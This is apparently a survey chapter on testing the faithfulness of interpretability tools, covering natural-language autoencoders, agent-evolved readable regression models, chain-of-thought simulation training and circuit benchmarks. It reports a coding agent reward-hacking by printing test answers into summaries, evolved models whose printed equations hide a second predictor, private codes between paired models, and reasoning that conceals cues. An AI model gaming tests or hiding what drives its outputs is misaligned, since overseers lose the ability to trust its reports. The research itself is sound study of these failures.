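Dingeto applied the audit to a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B reading ordinary web text. The NLA's descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

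The score depended mainly on the general subject of the description. Paraphrasing the description lowered the score only to 0.75, while masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. In another test, about 75% of the claims in a randomly chosen description were false, and choosing the most truthful of five descriptions only reduced this to 69%.

Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the reconstruction responds only weakly to information it does use. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, a reconstruction-based test recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% (2.1 / 0.28). This estimate is rough because the two tests work differently, but the share would still be small.

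The audit also depends on clean edits. One language model Dingeto tried as the editor made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. It often also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The editor used for the final figures made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Many of the details may be ungrounded because the activation doesn't contain them. Dingeto trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict one property directly from an activation. After correcting for chance, their accuracy was about 6% on specific facts and 18% on the general subject. A verbaliser that describes such an activation in detail must get most of the details elsewhere, such as from what it learned in training about similar texts.

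### Private codes

Ordinary text makes it hard to know everything an activation contains, so Dingeto also built small target models that read only template stories. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA reads an activation from a point after the first three and before the last two, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending. For one story, the description scored 0.94:

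| Part of the story | True value | Verbaliser's description | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

Three of the false words matter to the reconstruction, but the only true word barely does. "Paint" can't be information about the activity, so the pair must be using it as a signal for something else in the activation. Dingeto uses the term *private code* for false wording that the partner's reconstruction depends on. Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, across two kinds of story. The share of grounded words exceeded the share of true words by 30 to 80 percentage points.

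To confirm that the codes were specific to the verbaliser and reconstructor pair, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbaliser's descriptions. The share of grounded words in the coded parts of the stories fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims that had been grounded stayed grounded. If the replacement were simply worse at using descriptions, the true claims should have lost their grounding too. The pattern also held with a reconstructor trained on differently worded templates.

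Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in *Have We Learned to Explain?* They studied explanation methods in which one model selects a few parts of an input and a second model predicts the answer from that selection. If the two train together, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of parts. For example, it could show the top left corner of an image for one answer and the bottom right corner for another, whatever those corners contain. Their remedy was also an independent reader, a predictor trained on randomly selected parts of the input, which therefore cannot learn the selector's code.

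No one has shown that a released NLA uses private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï had a model outside the pair rewrite the descriptions. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description, but one in twenty moved it by more than 25%.

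These tests would reveal a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss the kind in the template stories, because a French translation of "at the market" still places the story at a market. Dingeto's audit of the released NLA is better evidence about that kind, because a code has to be grounded and few of the specific claims were. The template stories may also make codes more likely, since the verbaliser names an activity and an ending that the activation doesn't contain, so those words can carry other information.

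### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto first tried to fix the descriptions by rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims. The reward went up, mostly because the verbaliser learned to restructure its sentences in ways that raised it, but a separate audit found no more grounded claims than before. Training the target so that its activations matched their reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that the reconstructions left out.

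The remedy that worked, called RECAP, changes the target without using its reconstructions. The researcher chooses some content in advance and adds simple linear predictors that must read this content from the target's activations. The target then trains on the combined loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × prediction loss

The weight *w* sets how much readability counts. On template stories, new NLAs trained on these targets described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The target's language-modelling loss rose by 0.001 nats per token.

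The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. With 64 chosen words, newly trained probes detected whether a word had appeared in the recent text with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for an ordinary version of the model. A new verbaliser's claims that a word was present were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary version. Probing the activation was still more reliable than reading the description.

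The probes can also check the descriptions. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the false word that keeps the reconstruction score highest. These substitutions avoided about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would incur. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but only 0.51 on the ordinary one.

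The model's loss rose more when more content had to stay readable. With 64 words, it rose by about 0.010 nats per token, which is within the margin of error and raises perplexity (a standard measure of a language model's uncertainty about the next token) by about 1%. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15 to 22% in perplexity. When Dingeto trained the model further without the extra predictors, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps, but using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

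RECAP only helps with content that someone chose to include, and on words outside the chosen list, the probes did no better than on the ordinary model. It also makes information readable without showing that the target model uses it. Altering the chosen information in the activations barely changed the model's behaviour.

### Rewarding true statements

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, leave the target alone and change what the description is for. Their method, AVPO, tries to rebuild the original text from the activation, and a separate frozen model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. If an answer is wrong, a person can read that text to see whether the information was already missing. The training reward combines three scores:

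reward = *a* × gist + *b* × detail + *c* × names and numbers

The first two measure how well a language model can answer a general and a specific question from the rebuilt text. The third compares the rebuilt text's names and numbers with those in the original, so an invented date lowers the reward.

For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO scored 0.59 on gist and 0.62 on detail when the same model did the rebuilding. The best existing method in the comparison, which did not include NLAs, scored 0.45 and 0.53. But Qwen3-32B both judged these results and supplied the training rewards, and a writer can adapt to a reader even when the reader is frozen. The share of outputs dominated by repeated phrases also rose from 0.6% to 28% during the reward training. A test on new kinds of text is more convincing because a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, did the scoring. In that test, AVPO invented patients'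 names in clinical summaries far less often than methods trained to answer questions directly.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage to NLA training in which a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but it made the NLA worse at reporting concepts they had injected into the target's activations. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is hard to get wrong.

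Like AVPO, this reward relies on claims that a judge can check against the text. It can discourage invented kings and dates, but it gives no direct feedback on claims that the model was planning a rhyme or suspected a test.

### More than the text itself?

Even a true description may add nothing for a consumer that can read the target's input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether such descriptions reveal anything about the target's internals. According to Dingeto's summary of their work, many of the tasks used to test these methods can be solved without access to the internals. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes the oracles' tendency to repeat nearby text to their training, which consists mostly of predicting that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge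 that a language model with the full input would probably do well on their five tests, so they use those tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

Bazzani and Mossing found tasks on which Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it saw NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the document itself. It had to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. The descriptions covered four to eight activations recorded as it read the document. The advantage held for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question. The activations apparently contained information that Qwen3-8B didn't use when answering from the document.

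The descriptions replaced the document instead of adding to it, so this isn't uplift in the strict sense. The advantage also depends on a weak reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given only the text, which leaves less for the descriptions to add.

In the same study, better reconstruction did not always mean better descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's public summary of the method, reports that descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing found this on every test for the first 100 of 500 training iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying the technique behind a maths answer. Scores on the tests with secret words and injected concepts kept improving for most of the training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information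 that helps the reconstructor may displace information useful to an auditor, and they call for objectives closer to the tasks people use the descriptions for.

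## Optimising outputs for a model reader

A natural-language autoencoder trains its writer and reader together, so the two can develop a private code. Keeping the reader fixed prevents them from adapting to each other, but the outputs can still become tailored to that reader and to the test. A search that keeps whatever raises the reader's score will keep clear and accurate descriptions, but also anything else that raises the score, including answers copied from the test.

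The automated search for better *Pando* tools was a small example of optimising outputs for a model reader. Singh and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran a much larger search, which could redesign the target models as well as the text describing them.

### Statistical models written for an agent to read

The targets are regression models, which predict a number from the columns of a table. Each one is a short Python program that can fit itself to data, make predictions and print a summary of itself. A coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, improves the program in a loop:

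1. Rewrite the program to try a new idea.
2. Fit it to 65 benchmark datasets and measure its prediction error.
3. Fit it to synthetic data, give GPT-4o only the printed summary, and count how many questions about the model GPT-4o answers correctly.
4. Record both results and start again.

Nine runs produced 467 working models. The score in step 3 is the share of tests passed. It doesn't measure uplift, because GPT-4o attempts the questions only with a summary.

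Some of the 200 tests cover which features matter, what the model predicts for a given input, how the prediction changes with the input, and which input would give a certain prediction. Others cover the model's structure or use data from more complicated formulas. The agent worked with 43 development tests, and Singh and colleagues kept the other 157 for evaluating the finished models.

One example uses ridge regression, a standard method that fits a weighted sum of the features while keeping the weights small. The data come from *y* = 3*x₀* + 2*x₁* plus noise, and a third feature, *x₂*, has no effect. The fitted model prints:

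*y* = 2.98*x₀* + 1.97*x₁* + 0.03*x₂* + 0.01

For *x₀* = 2 and zeros elsewhere, the prediction is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. GPT-4o passed three of the four tests in this example. It failed the inverse test, although finding the *x₀* that gives a chosen prediction only required subtracting 0.01 and dividing by 2.98. Across all models, GPT-4o passed the inverse test 25% of the time and correctly named the most important feature 97% of the time.

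Some tests check GPT-4o's answer against the fitted model, and others check it against the formula that generated the data. The two nearly agree for this ridge regression, but they could differ for other models.

### Near-best predictions with a readable summary

Singh and colleagues ranked every model by its prediction error on each dataset and rescaled the average rank so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. The readability scores below come from the held-out tests.

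| Model | Prediction rank | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | 0.36 | 80% |
| The most readable existing models | 0.60–0.82 | 66–69% |

HingeEBM predicted almost as well as TabPFN, and its summary let GPT-4o answer more than four times as many questions. To check whether this result depended on GPT-4o, the researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 take the tests for 41 of the models. Their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85.

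The absolute scores agreed less well. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the summary lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, TabPFN fell to about zero and HingeEBM scored 50%. The 41 models also ranged from almost unreadable to very readable, so the correlation could be high even if the readers disagreed about which model was the most readable.

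The choice of reader also affected what the search produced. When GPT-5.4 was the reader in the loop, the agent mostly developed variants of linear regression and small decision trees instead of models like HingeEBM. The most readable model it developed passed 73% of the held-out tests and predicted about as well as ordinary linear regression, which passed 69%.

### Summaries that contained the answers

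Some evolved models scored well on the development tests but much worse on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues inspected them and found that many printed the answers to the development tests in their summaries. This is *reward hacking*, raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. The agent's instructions prohibited writing out the answers without building a model. The problem was most prominent with Codex at its highest reasoning setting.

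GPT-4o read the summary correctly in these cases, but the summary revealed the answer, as the leaking explanations did in the early simulatability tests. Repeating that answer does not help with a new question.

The researchers removed the models whose held-out scores had dropped suspiciously, and found a correlation of 0.65 between development and held-out scores among the rest. Removing the models whose two scores disagreed most raises the correlation, so 0.65 overstates how well a development score predicts a held-out one across all the models the search produced.

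The held-out tests can detect memorised answers, but they also use the same six categories and the same kind of synthetic data, so they would miss a trick that works on every question of this kind.

### A simple equation and a hidden predictor

In eight of the ten evolved models that Singh and colleagues examined closely, the printed text is determined separately from the predictions. HingeEBM first fits a sum of lines that can bend at certain values of each feature. If enough of a pattern remains in the errors, it fits them with an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a flexible curve for each feature. Its predictions use both parts, but its printed summary leaves out the EBM and reduces the bent lines to one slope per feature, under the heading "Ridge Regression", which is a different method.

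The researchers fitted it to data from *y* = 2*x₀* + 0.5*x₁* + *f*(*x₂*) plus noise, where *f* has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above. HingeEBM printed:

*y* = 1.97*x₀* + 0.52*x₁* + 1.54*x₂* − 0.12

The coefficient of 1.54 is close to the slope of *x₂* above zero. Singh and colleagues describe it as approximating the average effect of *x₂*, but the average of the two slopes is 0.9. With the other features at zero and *x₂* = 2, the equation gives 2.95, close to the true value of 3. With *x₂* = −2, it gives −3.19, but the true value is −0.6. The hidden EBM corrects for the change in slope, so anyone who predicts the model's output from the equation will be far off when *x₂* is negative.

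HingeEBM's prediction rank measures the full predictor, while its readability score largely measures the printed equation. On synthetic data with a simple pattern, the EBM may have little to correct in that equation. GPT-4o can also pass a test using an equation that differs from the predictor if the correct answer comes from the data-generating formula. A readability score of 71% therefore doesn't show how closely the equation follows the predictor on the 65 benchmark datasets.

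A researcher could measure this directly by comparing the equation's predictions with the model's own and computing the fraction of variance explained, the score used for NLAs. A value of 1 would mean that the equation reproduces every prediction. Another evolved model, SmartAdditive, runs a similar check for each feature. It prints a slope if a straight line explains more than 90% of the variation in that feature's learned curve, and a table of values otherwise. On the same data, it printed a table for *x₂*, from which a reader would get −0.38 at *x₂* = −2.

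A later variant lowered the threshold to 70%. If *x₂* is normally distributed around zero, a straight line explains about 86% of the variation in *f*, so the variant would probably print a single slope and hide the bend.

A simplified display is a fair summary of a model if it closely matches the model's predictions on the inputs the reader will ask about and is labelled as an approximation. By this standard, HingeEBM's summary is misleading whenever the EBM is active, because nothing in it indicates that the model has a second part.

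The search found this design more than once. RidgeRFResid, from another run, prints a linear equation but adds 0.6 times the output of a hidden 100-tree random forest to its predictions. This combination does well on both scores because the hidden part improves predictions without making the summary harder to read.

### Better analysis of the data

The evolved models helped agents with a realistic task. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of research questions and their datasets. One question is whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Expert analysts worked on each question independently, and the benchmark records which variables, data transformations and statistical models they considered justifiable.

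Singh and colleagues gave four agents a package of ten evolved models and ran the agents on 13 *BLADE* datasets. GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with the experts' and scored them from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot CLI (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
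| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

The control prompts, which recommended an existing package in the same words, changed the two Copilot agents' scores by between −2.4% and +3.4%. Emphasising a package therefore can't by itself explain their gains. It may explain about a third of Codex's gain, since Codex improved by 2.7% and 2.8% with the two existing packages.

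The summaries helped on a mortgage lending dataset, for example. HingeEBM's list of slopes revealed a small effect of the applicant's gender, and the Gemini agent's average score rose from 4.6 to 8.6.

None of this shows that the summaries describe the models faithfully, because the experts' analyses are about the data rather than the models. An agent that reports a small effect of gender deserves credit if the data support it, even if HingeEBM's predictions don't use gender that way. If someone replaced the hidden EBM with any other correction and left the printed slopes unchanged, an agent that relied on those slopes would write the same report and get the same score.

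Further caution is warranted because GPT-4o judged the analyses after serving as the reader in the search. Its biases may have influenced both the tools and the scores.

### Training a model's reasoning to help a simulator

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) optimised a language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This reasoning often omits something that decided the answer. In their main experiments, the target model answers a two-option question that comes with a cue, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key. A fixed consumer model, the simulator, reads the question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the target would answer without the cue.

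The training has five steps:

1. Run the target on each question with and without the cue.
2. Accept the reasoning if it leads the simulator to the target's real answer without the cue.
3. If it doesn't, have an untrained copy of the target rewrite the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer. Allow up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator.
4. Train the target to produce the accepted reasoning and avoid the rejected reasoning.
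5. Repeat for up to six rounds.

Step 4 minimises this loss:

loss = −*R* log *p*(accepted) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(rejected))

Here *p* is the probability that the target assigns to a piece of reasoning and its answer. The weight *R* is larger when reading the reasoning changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. The target, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, originally called the matter minor and agreed with her. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would adjust to her view. It still answered no, but the simulator could now tell that her opinion had changed the answer.

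Hase and Potts score the simulator by how well it detects the influence of cues:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

The G-mean combines recall, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies, with the false-alarm rate, so a simulator that never flags a cue scores zero. Training the target raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. A simulator given only the target's answers didn't improve, so the gain came from the target's reasoning. The improvement also carried over to new cues and to datasets the target had not trained on.

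The method helped much less with other changes to the question. When a language model wrote related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least", training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about two points on four datasets and not at all on a fifth. On two of those four, the gain came from changes in the target's answers, because the simulator that saw only those answers improved too. The method also worked poorly on cues that argued against an option, raising the G-mean from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one.

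One reason may be that related questions can differ from the original in many ways, so the target may be unable to predict which parts of its reasoning the simulator will need. A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests this. They put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, so the target had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it and could only guess which cue to discuss.

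The reward also checks only a small part of what the target writes. The experiment supports the admission about the doughnut, because the answer changes when the woman's opinion is removed. It provides no evidence for the reasons the target gives for its "yes", because the simulator needs only the "yes". Training can also change the behaviour that the reasoning is meant to explain. Hase and Potts found that too large a weight could make the target follow cues more often, and they chose the weight partly to prevent this.

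### Checks on an optimised output

An optimiser cannot prepare answers in advance if the tests stay hidden from it. Singh and colleagues suggest letting the coding agent submit models to a testing service, so that the agent never sees the questions or expected answers.

Changing the reader can reveal outputs that suit only the reader used in training. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write rules about which requests it refuses, with a language model judging whether its responses followed them. With naive training, the rules often became "be safe", which fits almost any response. The researchers replaced the single judge with a jury whose members applied conflicting ethical theories and so should disagree about a vague rule. They also made the model state what it would and would not write. They stress that the training requests must include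 both ones the model refuses and ones it answers, because otherwise a vague rule will score as well as a precise one.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not judged the training, then predicted whether Llama would refuse new requests. The rules' normalised gain, the measure Mayne and colleagues used, rose from −0.09 to 0.81. In another test, Gemini wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its rules. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards.

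Even when a new reader confirms that a rule predicts behaviour, the rule may not be informative about the subject. When asked how it handles requests about human control over AI, one trained model replied that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems. This rule was consistent with the model's behaviour, because the model complied with the requests about AI control in the published examples. Pres and colleagues could also raise agreement by training the responses to follow the rules. This reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the rules then made Gemini's predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −0.29.

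The remaining check is to take the correct answers from the target itself. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show what can happen otherwise. They told a model to solve maths problems without using the solutions supplied in the prompt. A reward model, given only the text, scored responses higher for correct answers and lower for admitting use of the solutions. Selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% but lowered the share that acknowledged the solutions from 2.7% to 1.7%.

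To fix this, they remove the forbidden information and run the target again. If its answer changes, they add a sentence to the response, shown only to the reward model, stating that the target used the information. They also tested this on a task of choosing a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions. The original model's explanations concealed such reliance 13.7% of the time. Training with the ordinary reward model raised this to 20.8%, and training with the added sentence lowered it to 10.7%.

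On the maths problems, the same method gave a slightly higher rate than ordinary training (28.3% compared with 27.2%). A stricter version, which added the sentence only if the original answer was correct and the new one was wrong, lowered the rate to 23.6%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore got a more reliable signal by using the correct answers, which an investigator may not have.

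## Testing circuits for faithfulness without a reader

Most of the tests described so far depend on a reader, but a researcher can test a circuit by intervening on the target model. If the circuit carries out a behaviour, the model should still show that behaviour when the researcher switches off everything outside the circuit.

### Ablating everything outside the circuit

The most studied example is *indirect object identification* (IOI). A language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". A circuit for this task consists of attention heads, MLP blocks, and the connections between them, called edges. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while MLP blocks process each position separately.

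*Ablating* a component means overwriting its activation so that it no longer carries information about the current input. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Counterfactual ablation, also called resample ablation, copies the component's activation from a matched prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the apple. This keeps every component at a value it actually takes on some input.

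Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer for the matched prompt. Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit to measure *m*(circuit), and ablates the whole model to measure *m*(empty).

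Suppose that the full model prefers "Mary" by 4. With every component ablated, it behaves as it would on the matched prompt and prefers "John" by 4, which counts as −4. With only the circuit intact, it prefers "Mary" by 2.4:

faithfulness = (2.4 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6.4 / 8 = 0.8

A score of 1 means the circuit alone produces the same preference as the full model, and a score of 0 means it recovers none of that preference. Subtracting the empty circuit's score serves the same purpose as subtracting the baseline in uplift. The score can exceed 1 if the ablated components were reducing the full model's preference for the right answer.

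*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs faithfulness with *completeness*, which reverses the test by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because the behaviour should disappear when the circuit is ablated. If the behaviour remains, other parts of the model can produce it too.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

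Adding edges usually makes a circuit more faithful, and the full model always scores 1. To compare methods fairly, Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the edges, the two summary scores are:

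CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, both from *k* = 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely it matches the full model, including the parts that make the model worse at the task, and its best value is 0. The difference matters because a circuit can outperform its model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark, in which one method reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on IOI. On average, the method's circuits preferred the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 does, so they poorly describe the strength of GPT-2's preference.

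The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The table gives the CMD of some of the methods:

| How the method chose edges | IOI, GPT-2 Small | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
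| Attribution patching, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge, which is much faster than ablating the edges one at a time. Information flow routes include an edge when one component's output closely resembles another's input, without testing whether the edge affects the answer. On the harder science questions, this method did no better than random choice.

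Searching with counterfactual ablation gave better circuits than searching with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to score the circuits.

Nobody knows the true circuits of these four language models, so the researchers also trained a model to perform IOI through a circuit they had specified. The best method ranked that circuit's edges above other edges with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. A method can therefore score almost perfectly on faithfulness in ordinary models and still misrank some edges in a model whose circuit is known.

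### What the score depends on

Wang and colleagues published the first IOI circuit for GPT-2 Small and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They ablated edges instead of whole components, used counterfactual activations instead of averages, or ablated every position in the text instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Even with the original procedure, the score varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

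Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one of its edges only for the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation deletes the positions and breaks the model, so the edge seems to belong in the circuit. Counterfactual ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so the edge seems unnecessary. Both results are correct, but working out positions counts as part of the task only under zero ablation, because counterfactual ablation leaves the positions intact. A set of prompts therefore does not define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric.

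Comparisons between circuits depend on similar choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model and from one in which 75% of the weights were zero, measuring overlap as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. Many attention heads had tied scores, so the overlap between the ten highest-scoring heads depended on how the selection rule broke ties. Breaking ties by the order in which the heads were listed gave an overlap of 0.67, which would suggest that the two models use much the same heads, while breaking them at random gave 0.03.

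The overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, about the same as a random baseline. Other findings were more stable. For example, repeated extractions agreed on which training conditions led to larger circuits. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their extraction rule, how they break ties, and a random baseline for any overlap.

### Several faithful circuits for one behaviour

A model can have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Each gave the right name on every test sentence with the rest of the model set to zero. Removing either reduced accuracy to about 46%, so both appear necessary.

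Their accuracy measure requires only that the right name be more probable than the wrong one, so the two circuits could differ in how strongly they prefer it. Matching the full model's logit difference would be a stricter test. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with treating a faithful circuit as the only mechanism behind a behaviour.

A circuit may also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. With one common discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Most of the circuits shared the same MLP blocks. The circuits that two discovery methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than the circuits that one method found for different tasks (0.56).

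Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied between examples. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. A researcher who wants to explain how a model does a particular task therefore needs to ablate both random components and other tasks' circuits as controls.

### Judging what an explanation says about a circuit

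Ablation tests the choice of components in a circuit, but not the accuracy of their descriptions. If a researcher swapped the descriptions of two attention heads, the circuit's faithfulness score would stay the same.

MIB's second track uses interventions to test claims about what particular features of a model's activations represent. Suppose a researcher claims that certain features record whether an addition carries a one. If the claim is right, copying those features from 30 + 47, which doesn't carry a one, into 17 + 25, which does, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons in tests of this kind. The method works only for descriptions precise enough to predict the result of an intervention, and many written explanations are not that precise.

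A common alternative is to compare the explanation with what experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on six published circuit analyses. Its agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in a circuit and 20 example prompts. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, chose experiments such as copying activations between prompts, and revised its account, using about 14 tool calls on average. It then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5 judged which published descriptions each of the agent's descriptions matched.

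The agent agreed with the experts fairly well. However, a simpler system that read a fixed set of results in one pass, without choosing any experiments, did about as well, and Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the agreement:

- **The published description may be wrong or incomplete.** One paper described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with the paper would lose marks for being right.
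- **The agent may remember the paper.** When asked directly, Claude listed the components of the IOI circuit and their roles without running an experiment. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and it usually avoided the paper's terminology, so the problem was easy to miss.
- **The agent may guess.** For a task about which object is in which box, Claude suggested an algorithm much like the published one, although it did not seem to know the paper. There are only a few plausible roles for a component in such a simple task.

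The researchers mixed the IOI results with scrambled ones to test whether the agent used its experiments at all. Accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. The tolerance for moderate noise is harder to interpret, since the agent could have relied on memory or recognised the pattern in partly scrambled data.

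Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the size of the change as a distance between heads, then measured whether heads in the same group were closer to each other than to heads in other groups. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's average scores fell in between. The check tests only the grouping, so a correct group gets the same score even if its description is false.

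Testing agents on circuits built from known programs avoids relying on unreliable reference answers or on papers the agents may have memorised. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers built this way, with 163 components in total. The best agent chose the right role from five options for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Written descriptions scored at most 0.59 out of 1.

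The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but 48% of its code runs ended in errors. Another agent correctly described the overall task for 83% of the transformers. This score doesn't measure uplift, because every agent also saw five examples of the transformer's inputs and outputs and might have recognised some tasks from those alone.

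### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

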